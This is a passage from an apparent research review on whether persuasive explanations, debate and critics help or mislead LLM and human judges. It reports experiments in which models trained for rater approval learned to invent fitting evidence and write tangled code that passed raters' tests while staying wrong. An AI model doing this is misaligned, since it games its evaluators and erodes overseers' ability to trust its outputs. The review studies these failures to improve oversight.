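The two experiments are consistent because they started from different baselines. The wrong solutions that Hwang and colleagues used already contained coherent reasoning, so their judges saw a plausible explanation before any appeal was added. The appeals then raised the score by about 1%. In JUPE, the judges started from a bare answer, and adding an explanation produced nearly all of the effect, whether or not the explanation was eloquent. Plausibility therefore probably matters more than eloquence for LLM judges. Removing every flattering or urgent phrase from the outputs would leave most of the effect in place.

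The persuasive versions in JUPE kept the original evidence and stayed within the same length, and even the most rhetorical technique scored below the middle of the five-point scale. The experiment therefore shows only that moderate rhetoric adds little to an explanation that is already plausible, and leaves open what strong rhetoric would do for an answer with no good reasons behind it. Cai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a stated source or date influenced LLM judges.

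Pointing to visual evidence can make judges less accurate. Another set had 120 questions about everyday scenes, each with one right and one wrong answer. The judges rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers when they saw the answer alone, 57.5% when it came with a plain explanation, and 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named. They also rejected fewer right answers (13.7%, then 4.0%, then 3.6%), but accuracy still fell from about 80% to 77% and then 73%. Although a box should make an answer easier to check, the judges seem to have taken it as support even when it was around the wrong object and so showed only that the object existed.

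### The judges that resisted

Two of the 14 judges rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% without an explanation to 67.7% with a plain one, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna resisted in different ways. Gemini became slightly stricter whenever text accompanied the answer, and the effect was the same size for vacuous text as for real explanations, so the content hardly mattered. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but vacuous text helped it too, so the reasons in the explanations can't account for all of the improvement. Luna's resistance was also incomplete. On the everyday scenes, a plain explanation lowered its rejection of wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8%.

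Skill at the underlying task does not explain which judges resisted explanations for wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash answered more of the questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro when both worked alone (73.9% against 65.0%), yet Flash's rejection rate for wrong answers fell by almost eight percentage points when they came with a plain explanation.

Cai and colleagues tested this more directly with 70 easy questions, for which GPT-5.4 mini wrote deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93% of these questions correctly themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when no explanation was given, but only about 77% when the explanation was persuasive. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, yet its rejection rate still fell by about six points. Evidently, a judge that answers a question correctly can still be more likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes with a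 persuasive explanation.

It is less clear whether larger judges resist better. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, appeals succeeded more often with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than with the 8-billion one, and more often with GPT-4o than with the smaller GPT-4o mini. JUPE's results suggest the opposite. The eight open models, none above 32 billion parameters, lost about 20 points on average, while four of the six commercial models lost between 4 and 13 and the other two resisted.

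Within each of the three open model families in JUPE, the largest model's rejection of wrong answers also fell the least. For Qwen3-VL, it fell by 40 points at 2 billion parameters, 23 at 8 billion and 18 at 32 billion. One reason for the disagreement may be that the 2025 study counts how often scores rose, not by how much, and a large judge's scores can rise often but only slightly. Larger judges are probably harder to mislead with plausible explanations, but a developer can't infer from a judge's size that it is safe from them.

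### Length and confident falsehoods

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested how an LLM judge chooses between a restrained true answer and a forceful false one. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally, while a second defended a false one in confident, emotional language and admitted no doubt. A third copy picked the answer it thought correct and gave its confidence. Neither side could reply to the other, so this was a comparison of two texts more than a debate.

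Their measure gives more weight to confident mistakes:

confidence-weighted error = (total confidence in wrong verdicts) ÷ (total confidence in all verdicts)

Suppose a judge decides ten cases and gets three wrong. If its confidence is 0.9 in each wrong verdict and 0.6 in each right one, the measure is 2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 4.2), or 39%, compared with a plain error rate of 30%.

Agarwal and Khanna capped both answers at lengths from 30 to 300 words. Most of the five judges did best at 90 to 120 words. They suggest that shorter answers gave the judge too little to go on, while longer ones left more room for emotional cues. Beyond 120 words, Mistral 7B's rate of confident errors rose again, while Phi-4 14B's stayed fairly low. But Phi-4 still reported high confidence when it was wrong, so a developer who discarded only its low-confidence verdicts would keep many of its mistakes.

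This is weak evidence about confidence as a rhetorical device. Only the false side was told to be forceful, so a wrong verdict might reflect the style, the appeal of a familiar misconception or the judge's own ignorance. Isolating the effect of style would have required giving the true side the same instruction. Length varied for both sides at once, so we can't tell from the results whether a judge favours the longer of two answers. The five models were also small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

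### Warnings, stricter instructions and solving first

The easiest safeguard is to warn the judge. Hwang and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 14B to disregard persuasion attempts and grade only the quality of the solution. On the one benchmark where they tried this, the warning reduced the effect of appeals to consistency and pity but did not work against appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring tended to increase the bias, because the judge worked the appeals into its justification.

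Cai and colleagues tried five one-sentence instructions on ten judges that received persuasive explanations. Discriminability and the criterion are again calculated from the average rates.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| Explanation, no safeguard | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
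| Warning that the explanation may bias the judge | 25.3% | 11.7% | 0.53 | −0.93 |
| Warning that the explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% | 0.55 | −0.94 |
| Summarize the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% | 0.49 | −0.94 |
| Find your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | −0.86 |
| Be conservative in accepting answers | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | −0.79 |

Both warnings raised the rejection of wrong answers by less than one point on average. This is unsurprising if plausible reasoning is what misleads the judge, because a warning about persuasion doesn't show it how to tell sound reasons from unsound ones.

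The instruction to be conservative worked best, recovering 6 of the 16 points lost because of the explanations. Most of this gain came from two small models, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B. Each model's rejection rate rose by more than 20 points for wrong answers, but also by about 15 points for right answers. The other eight judges gained only about two points on average, and two of them rejected slightly fewer wrong answers than before.

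A safeguard that has no effect on average can also help a particular judge. Instructing judges to summarize the explanation first made no difference overall, but it raised Gemini 3 Flash's rejection rate for wrong answers from 30.8% to 41.7% and lowered Gemma 3-12B's from 25.8% to 15.8%. A developer has to test each instruction on the judge that will use it, with both right and wrong answers.

None of the instructions changed discriminability much, and the best one moved the criterion only part of the way back. A developer who needs only the final answer checked can do better by hiding the explanation. The judges then reject 40.2% of wrong answers, but also 22.5% of right ones. The explanation can't be hidden when the judge must assess the reasoning too, as with a mathematical proof.

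Asking judges to solve the problem first seems a natural remedy for their failure to use what they knew on easy questions, but it recovered only about three points. The test was weak, however. The same prompt told the judges to output only their verdict, and they ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so they had little or no room to work out an answer. They also saw the explanation from the start. In the experiment with alien patients, people who often followed flawed advice seemed to benefit from answering before they saw the AI's recommendation. The equivalent for an LLM judge would be to record its own answer before seeing the candidate's answer and explanation.

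## Experiments that compare debate with a single adviser

Debate gives judges something new to weigh, which the warnings and instructions in the last experiments did not. An opponent can point out a flaw in an explanation or supply a fact that it leaves out. Researchers measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer. In most of these experiments, that answer is wrong about half the time.

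### Early experiments with hidden texts

In the earliest experiments, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people hard reading-comprehension questions along with one or two turns of debate, and the debates did not help them answer. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) then made the judge depend much more on the debaters, who were human and could read and quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate did better than consultancy in this setting, according to Carro and colleagues, who review these experiments.

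In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with LLMs. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters had the whole story, while the judges saw only the question, the two answers and the arguments. Debate and consultancy both ran for three rounds with the same limit of 900 words in total, so a consultant could write twice as much per turn as each debater. The researchers picked the 21 human judges from a group of 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well.

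| Judge | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% right | 78% | 88% |
| LLM | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Adding an opponent cut people's error rate from 22% to 12%. The LLM judge improved even more, but its accuracy was still well below the 92.5% it reached when it could read the story itself.

Whenever any speaker quoted the story, a program checked whether those words appeared in it and labelled the quote verified or unverified. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotes. If the judge follows this instruction, a speaker can't win with an invented passage, but a real passage can still mislead. Suppose a consultant claims that a character betrayed his crew, and quotes him promising to do it. The quote passes the check even if the character says in the next line that he was joking, though in a debate an opponent could quote that line too.

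Consultants also had the quote-verification tool, so it can't explain the gap between debate and consultancy. The LLM judge did barely better than chance when a consultant had verified quotes but no opponent.

### Why an opponent changes the effect of persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive. An LLM wrote several drafts of each speech (16 in the main comparison), and another model picked the one it rated most likely to convince the judge. Like the judge, this second model couldn't see the story, so it favored speeches that would convince someone who hadn't read it. Greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate when they heard a single consultant but more accurate when they heard a debate.

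Arithmetic explains part of the difference. Suppose half of a consultant's answers are right, and the judge accepts a share *a* of the right answers and a share *b* of the wrong ones.

consultant's success rate = ½(*a* + *b*)

judge's accuracy = ½(*a* + 1 − *b*)

A consultant who always wins has *a* = *b* = 1, so the judge is right exactly half the time. In a debate, the two sides can't both win, so extra skill changes the judge's accuracy only if it helps one side more than the other.

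It helped the side with the right answer more. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 versions of the debaters and gave each an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. Each version had one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, the ratings imply that

P(right answer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*A*/400))

where *A* is the model's rating for right answers minus its rating for wrong ones. An advantage of 100 points gives the right answer a 64% chance of winning, 200 points gives 76%, and 300 points gives 85%. The more persuasive a model was overall, the larger its advantage tended to be. With consultants the opposite happened, and selection for persuasiveness helped those who defended wrong answers more.

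The most likely reason is that persuasive skill in a debate includes finding passages that refute the other side, and the story contains more such passages for the side that is right. A consultant has no opponent to refute them. Better wording may also help consultants more when they defend a wrong answer, because judges already accept most right answers.

This is the best evidence so far that persuasiveness can help a judge reach the truth when the persuader faces an opponent. But it covers only one kind of question, and it comes from selecting among drafts, which is a much weaker pressure than training a model to win. It also depends on a text that answers the question, which both debaters can quote but the judge can't see.

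Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) hid no text from the judge in some of their tests, which included mathematics, coding and logic. Carro and colleagues report that debate in these tests did not reliably beat simply asking the judge to answer the question, and that it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) interpret this as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence and not from checking it better. An evaluator who has the whole proof but can't follow it needs a different kind of help from one who needs quotations from a document they can't see.

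### Judges with strong opinions about COVID-19

Evaluators come to public controversies with firm beliefs, which they don't have about a science-fiction story they haven't read. The belief bias that worried Irving and colleagues could therefore decide the verdict on a controversy before the debate starts.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. They assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, using sources the researchers supplied. The judge could question the speakers over three rounds, and a session took about 11 minutes. The researchers ran 448 sessions with debaters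 and 448 with a consultant.

| Judges | Protocol | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both sceptics and people with mainstream views. It was clearly better than consultancy only among people with mainstream views, whom a single consultant often talked out of right answers. Among sceptics, debate's lead of 4.7 points over consultancy could easily be due to chance.

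Rahman and colleagues report results separately for when the consultant was right and when it was wrong, so we can calculate how consultancy changed judges' decisions. Before the session, 62% of judges already held the consultant's answer when it was right, and 39% when it was wrong. Afterwards, these figures rose to 84% and 63%. Judges became only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discriminability rose from 0.58 to 0.67), but much more inclined to accept the consultant's answer (the criterion moved from about 0 to −0.66). People who took the quiz with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had changed in the same way.

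A debate doesn't give judges a single recommended answer to accept. Assuming judges favoured neither debater at the start, their accuracy before and after the debate corresponds to a rise in discriminability from 0.67 to 1.05. Debate seems to have helped people tell true claims from false ones, whereas one-sided advice hardly helped.

Debate helped mostly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Among judges who began with a right answer but little confidence in it, 41% gave it up after consultancy, compared with 12% after debate. Debate did less to correct mistakes. Judges who were confident and wrong corrected themselves in 33% of debates and 42% of consultancies, a difference that may be due to chance.

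Judges' confidence also tracked their accuracy better after debate. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the truth (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate but 0.335 after consultancy, where they heard only one adviser, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

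Each of the 68 people judged several claims, so the 896 sessions carry less information than 896 separate people would. In a further experiment with the same kind of debate, LLM judges were right 69.8% of the time by default and 78.5% when the researchers gave them personas modelled on people with differing beliefs. An LLM may have learned the facts about COVID-19 in training, however, so its accuracy after a debate doesn't show how much the debate helped. Rahman and colleagues tested claims about climate change only on LLM judges, so there is no comparison with people on that topic.

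### People judging unfamiliar subjects

Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few people know well, including mirror molecules, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. For each of 100 questions, they wrote one true and one false statement. For example, one debater argued that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, while the other falsely argued that the country only paid for exploratory research and then gave up. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will find the false statement easier to believe.

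Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words each. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant gain, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, which uses a single adviser. The difference is clearer in the number of people who changed their minds.

| Protocol | Started wrong and ended right | Started right and ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
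| Debate (92 people) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

When a single consultant advised them, people abandoned right answers as easily as wrong ones. In debate, people who started out wrong changed their minds more than three times as often as people who started out right.

These figures are weaker evidence for debate over a single adviser than they appear, because the people assigned to debate happened to start ten points lower. A developer cares about final accuracy, and debate led by only nine points on that measure, with a margin of error of about 15. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, but only modest evidence that it left them more accurate than a single adviser would have. Rahman and colleagues' larger study makes the second conclusion more likely.

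Consultancy also made people more confident. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68. A developer who uses debate can get more accurate verdicts by keeping only the confident ones. Among people who had judged debates, accuracy was 61% overall and 74% for verdicts with confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy to 75% but left only 28% of the verdicts.

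Debate did not fully overcome mistaken beliefs. People with a mistaken belief about the general subject, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed, went from 20% right on the specific question to 44%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related fact that the debate had not covered. After the debate, 58.4% answered correctly, about the same share as for the debated fact. The confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the result is consistent with guessing. If the debate did help, people learned something about the subject and did not just adopt one debater's claim.

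One weakness is that no experts checked whether the statements were true. The general statements that the researchers marked true include the claim that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, which a specialist might dispute. If some statements marked true are doubtful, a careful judge who rejected them would count as misled.

### Voting and discussion

Since a jury can correct errors that its members don't share, Carro and colleagues tried several ways of combining verdicts. For voting, they formed 72 groups of three people who had already judged the same debate alone. In weighted voting, votes from more confident people counted for more.

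| Method | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Weighted voting was the most accurate method they tried on people, but it beat a simple majority by only two groups out of 72, which is no evidence that weighting by confidence helps. The same people also voted before the debate, so most of the rise of nearly 20 points came from the debate. Individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 63% of the time by majority vote, almost exactly what the groups achieved. A small jury therefore seems to add a few points to the gain from debate.

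Discussing a debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In one experiment, people read a debate and then talked it over in an online chat for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the chat and 62.2% afterwards, though their confidence rose by five points. When people discussed the debate with two LLMs instead, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. A developer who can afford three raters should probably have them vote separately rather than ask them to agree.

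Panels of LLM judges did even worse at discussion. Carro and colleagues instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true general belief about the subject and others to hold a false one, then had them discuss the debate. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered the panel's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop occurred in panels where the majority held the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

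Even when the panels did not have to agree, judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view, and they did so more often when their own view was right than when it was wrong.

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Mistaken minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
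| 7 varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

This could mean that wrong answers are more persuasive among similar judges. The evidence is weak, because a test that accounted for the judges' confidence could not rule out chance (*p* = 0.22). Another possible explanation is simply that the copies told to hold a false belief followed that instruction more rigidly.

Variety among the judges reversed the pattern, and with seven judges the reversal was too large to be chance. Discussion also raised the accuracy of the varied panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. The varied judges differed in both model family and demographic persona, so we can't tell which kind of variety mattered. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference, whether or not the judges were varied.

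### LLM judges with nothing to learn

Individual LLM judges gained much less from debate than people did. The table gives the LLM judges' accuracy when the researchers had not told them to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
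| Gemma 3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall are statistically significant. Most of these models already knew the facts, so the debater arguing for the true answer could tell them little that was new, while the other debater gave them reasons to doubt what they knew. Gemma's number of right answers fell by about a third, to the level of guessing. A single consultant was no better than a debate for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

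In the hidden-text experiments, by contrast, the LLM judge started at 48% accuracy and had no way to work out the answer alone, so almost any real evidence helped. Developers who plan to use debate with an LLM judge should first measure how often the judge is right without it. If the judge is already right nine times in ten, a fluent argument for the wrong answer may cause more errors than the rest of the debate corrects.

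### When a critic helps an LLM judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for a rule that predicts when an opponent will help. Their protocol is closer to how developers would use an LLM judge in training. One model writes an answer and argues for it. In debate, a second copy of the same model acts as a critic, reading the answer and saying whether it agrees, so neither copy has to argue for a position it disagrees with. A weaker model, the judge, then accepts or rejects the answer. In the comparison protocol, the judge reads only what the first model wrote.

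The problems were 976 programming tasks, which hidden tests could mark, and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The judges saw the whole problem, so the critic had no secret document to quote. The table shows the judges' mistakes as percentages of all their verdicts.

| Writer and critic | Judge | Wrong answers accepted, no critic | Wrong answers accepted, with critic | Right answers rejected, no critic | Right answers rejected, with critic |
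|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (puzzles) | Gemini 3 Flash | 18.3 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (puzzles) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.7 | 18.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | Qwen3.5-35B | 16.0 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | gpt-oss-20B | 13.5 | 13.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 7.5 |

In the first three pairings, the critic removed between a third and a little over half of the false acceptances without making the judge reject more right answers. None of the instructions that Cai and colleagues gave their judges improved discriminability nearly as much. In the other two pairings, the critic did not reliably help.

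Elasky and colleagues find that the successful pairings met two conditions. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just reporting them. Neither condition held where debate failed. The judge gpt-oss-20B did some checking of its own in 82% of its correct verdicts when there was only a writer, but in 31% when there was also a critic.

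In one case, a program had to build a tree of *n* points with a given total for the sizes of its branches. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only totals below *n*. The critic pointed this out. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, then tried a case that neither side had mentioned, with three points and a total of 3, and found that the program would produce a tree with a total of 5. Without the critic, the judge had worked through the examples in the problem statement, found that the program handled them correctly, and accepted it.

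In the other case, a program printed 4 for the input 0 when the right output was 1. The critic named that input but misstated what the program would print. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table that wrongly gave the program a special rule for 0, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

This account is promising, but five pairings are too few to establish it. The pairings where the critic helped also tended to involve more capable models, so general ability may explain part of the pattern. Before relying on debate, a developer can still test both conditions with little effort on a sample of problems with known answers.

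The gain also depends on how well the judge does alone. When Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the larger Qwen3.5-122B as judge, the critic's benefit fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points of macro-F1. This measure averages the judge's separate scores on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. With a critic, the larger judge did about as well as the smaller one, but it did much better without one.

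The result also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. The original prompt warned the judge that the writer's defence might be biased and told it to check independently. Removing these and two other instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's score without a critic by about eight points and halved the critic's apparent benefit to 7.3 points. The warnings had led the judge to report bugs in correct programs. But the same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, so a developer can't assume that either adding or removing sceptical instructions will help a judge.

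The judges needed someone who had checked the answer, and further argument added little. The critic's opening assessment provided nearly all of the benefit, and in the three successful pairings the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. In one pairing, stopping after the opening assessment cut the cost of judging a program from about 6 cents to 2 cents. In two pairings, the researchers also tried adding a second writer who defended its own answer, but one judge did no better and the other did worse.

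### The errors that remain

Even where the critic helped, at least 70% of the judge's mistakes were false acceptances. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read and classify transcripts to find out why. The patterns are pronounced, but the exact rates are uncertain because no person checked the labels.

In at least 89% of the false acceptances on the logic puzzles, the judge adopted the rule that the writer had proposed, confirmed that the answer obeyed it, and never checked whether the rule itself was right. Cai and colleagues' judges did something similar when they checked whether an explanation fitted the answer instead of looking at the image. On the programming tasks, the two judges that the critic did not help mostly repeated the speakers' claims, and judges often ran only the tests that the speakers had already published.

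On the puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer mistakes overall when the writer gave an explanation defending its answer. It rejected far fewer right answers (2.5% of verdicts instead of 21.0%) but accepted more wrong ones (27.7% instead of 16.0%). A developer who tracked only accuracy would approve of the explanations and miss the rise in accepted wrong answers, which is the kind of error that training rewards.

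Critics made mistakes too. Depending on the pairing, they endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of their assessments, usually because they had adopted the writer's approach. They objected to right answers less often, in under 2% of assessments on the puzzles and 3% to 11% on code. A false objection to code typically described the program doing something it would never do. A judge that doesn't run the program will have trouble spotting this error, and the objection can persuade without flattery, urgency or emotion.

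A simple safeguard for code is to let the judge run it. Like verified quotation, this replaces a speaker's word with a mechanical check. Elasky and colleagues did not try this with their judges, and it works only if the tests are sound. In their earlier experiment on the benchmark BigCodeBench, judges approved 90% of failing programs after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers blame faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, which made good programs count as failures. Their review of the benchmark found problems in 57% of its tasks.

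### What the debaters knew and how hard they tried to mislead

The experiments gave debaters very different advantages over the evaluator, and most did little to test what a debater could achieve through style.

| Study | Evaluators | What the debaters had that the evaluator lacked | What favoured a persuasive style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 21 people; LLMs | The whole story | Selecting drafts for the judge's approval |
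| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people; LLMs | Reference sources | Only the instruction to argue a side |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 people in five experiments; LLMs | Knowledge from training | Only the instruction to argue a side |
| Elasky and colleagues | 5 LLMs | Greater ability | Nothing for the critic, which chose its own side |

None of these experiments gave a rhetorical device to only one debater, which Liu and colleagues did in their detective stories. Khan and colleagues came closest to testing rhetoric. They had a model choose the most convincing draft, which would also favor confident or flattering phrases if those swayed the model. But they did this for both debaters, and word limits and verified quotes restricted what style could achieve. Their result shows that debate can withstand more persuasive speakers on both sides, but not what happens when the debater arguing for the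 false answer is the more persuasive one.

The assigned statements in Carro and colleagues' experiments also made the dishonest debater's job harder, because it had to defend whichever falsehood the researchers had written instead of picking one that its evaluator was likely to believe. Today's LLMs may also be bad at lying, because developers train them to be truthful. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a consistent position, in case the two sides drifted into agreement. Some of the honest side's advantage in these debates may therefore come from the debaters' truthfulness training or lack of practice, and training them to win could remove it.

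The experiments also did not test the effects of time pressure or emotion. Rahman and colleagues' judges spent about 11 minutes on each claim, and Carro and colleagues excluded people who finished unusually quickly. Paid raters often have less time, and a debate gives them more to read than an answer alone. If they skim the opponent's speech, they are in effect relying on a single adviser.

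## Training experiments: models rewarded for an evaluator's approval

Most of the experiments on debate used LLMs without further training. Training a model on an evaluator's approval can teach it to mislead the evaluator, even if nobody intends this.

If a question is too hard for the model, all the answers it tries during training may be wrong, but some will still be more convincing than others. The model can then learn only how to be more convincing from that question. We should therefore expect the most misleading persuasion when the model can't find the right answer and the evaluator can't check it.

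### Higher approval without more right answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test, with human raters, of whether models rewarded for approval learn to mislead. In one task, an LLM answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words) and argued for its answer. In the other, an LLM wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

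Having people rate every output would have cost too much, so the researchers trained the models on substitutes for human ratings. For the passages, they used two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments in Khan and colleagues' experiments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For the programming problems, they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

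People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
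|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models gave hardly any more right answers after training. We can use this to work out which outputs won the extra approval. Approving one more right output removes a wrong verdict, while approving one more wrong output adds one. If the share of right outputs stayed the same, then

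extra approvals of wrong outputs = ½ (rise in approval + rise in wrong verdicts)

extra approvals of right outputs = ½ (rise in approval − rise in wrong verdicts)

For every hundred programs, raters approved about 14 more wrong ones and no more right ones. With the Chatbot Arena reward, they approved about eight more wrong answers and one more right one. With the other reward model, they approved about 11 more wrong answers and five fewer right ones. These figures are approximate because correctness changed slightly. Still, training on approval seems to have lowered raters' discriminability, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's arguments in the quiz mainly shifted people's decision criterion.

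The models invented evidence before training too, but it was often irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the evidence they invented fitted the answer, and they were better at picking out real sentences that seemed to support it. They argued consistently for one answer instead of drifting to the other, and their fallacies were harder to spot.

After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while a program from before training passed 58.3% of them but failed the rater's first test. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, which raters found hard to follow, so they had to rely on testing. Tangled code is nearly the opposite of eloquence, but it wins approval in a similar way, by making the output harder to judge on its merits.

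The raters had not become careless. They used the full three minutes for answers from both models, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues used the same kind of training but rewarded the models for being correct. The models became more correct and misled raters far less often. The errors in the original reward therefore seem to be responsible for the misleading outputs.

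Raters would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish a passage in the three minutes allowed, so they must have searched it for the relevant parts. With an hour, they might have caught more invented quotations. But the researchers never varied the time limits, so the experiment is not evidence that hurry makes this kind of training more harmful, or that a longer limit would prevent the harm.

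### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage. The LLM in training received only the beginning, cut off at 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged this too little to determine the right answer to 86% to 89% of the questions. On most questions, then, the LLM could only guess, and the reward model could only score how plausible the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the LLM learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

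They then reran the Chatbot Arena version with the whole passage available to both models. They also used a newer LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, and had it reason before it answered. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they withheld part of the passage again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Even then, it did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result.

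In a response printed with the critique, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately gave the reward model limited information so that it would represent people who don't have time to check a long article. This is an extreme form of time pressure, because the rater never opens the source. Their reason also doesn't justify cutting the LLM's own copy of the passage, a cut they defend only as common practice where computing power is limited.

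The critique covers one of the three experiments and includes no new human ratings. Cropping also affected about a third of the programming problems, but nobody has rerun that experiment without it. The raters had the complete passage and still accepted more wrong answers, so the trained models did mislead people. We can't infer how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a developer would normally give the model enough information to answer the question.

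### Training with a critic

Debate might prevent judge hacking if a critic learns to expose the writer's tricks as fast as the writer learns them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to report that training debaters against each other made the judge more accurate. The researchers assigned each debater a side and measured the judge's verdicts. A developer who trains a model this way will mostly use its answers without a debate, so it matters more whether those answers improve.

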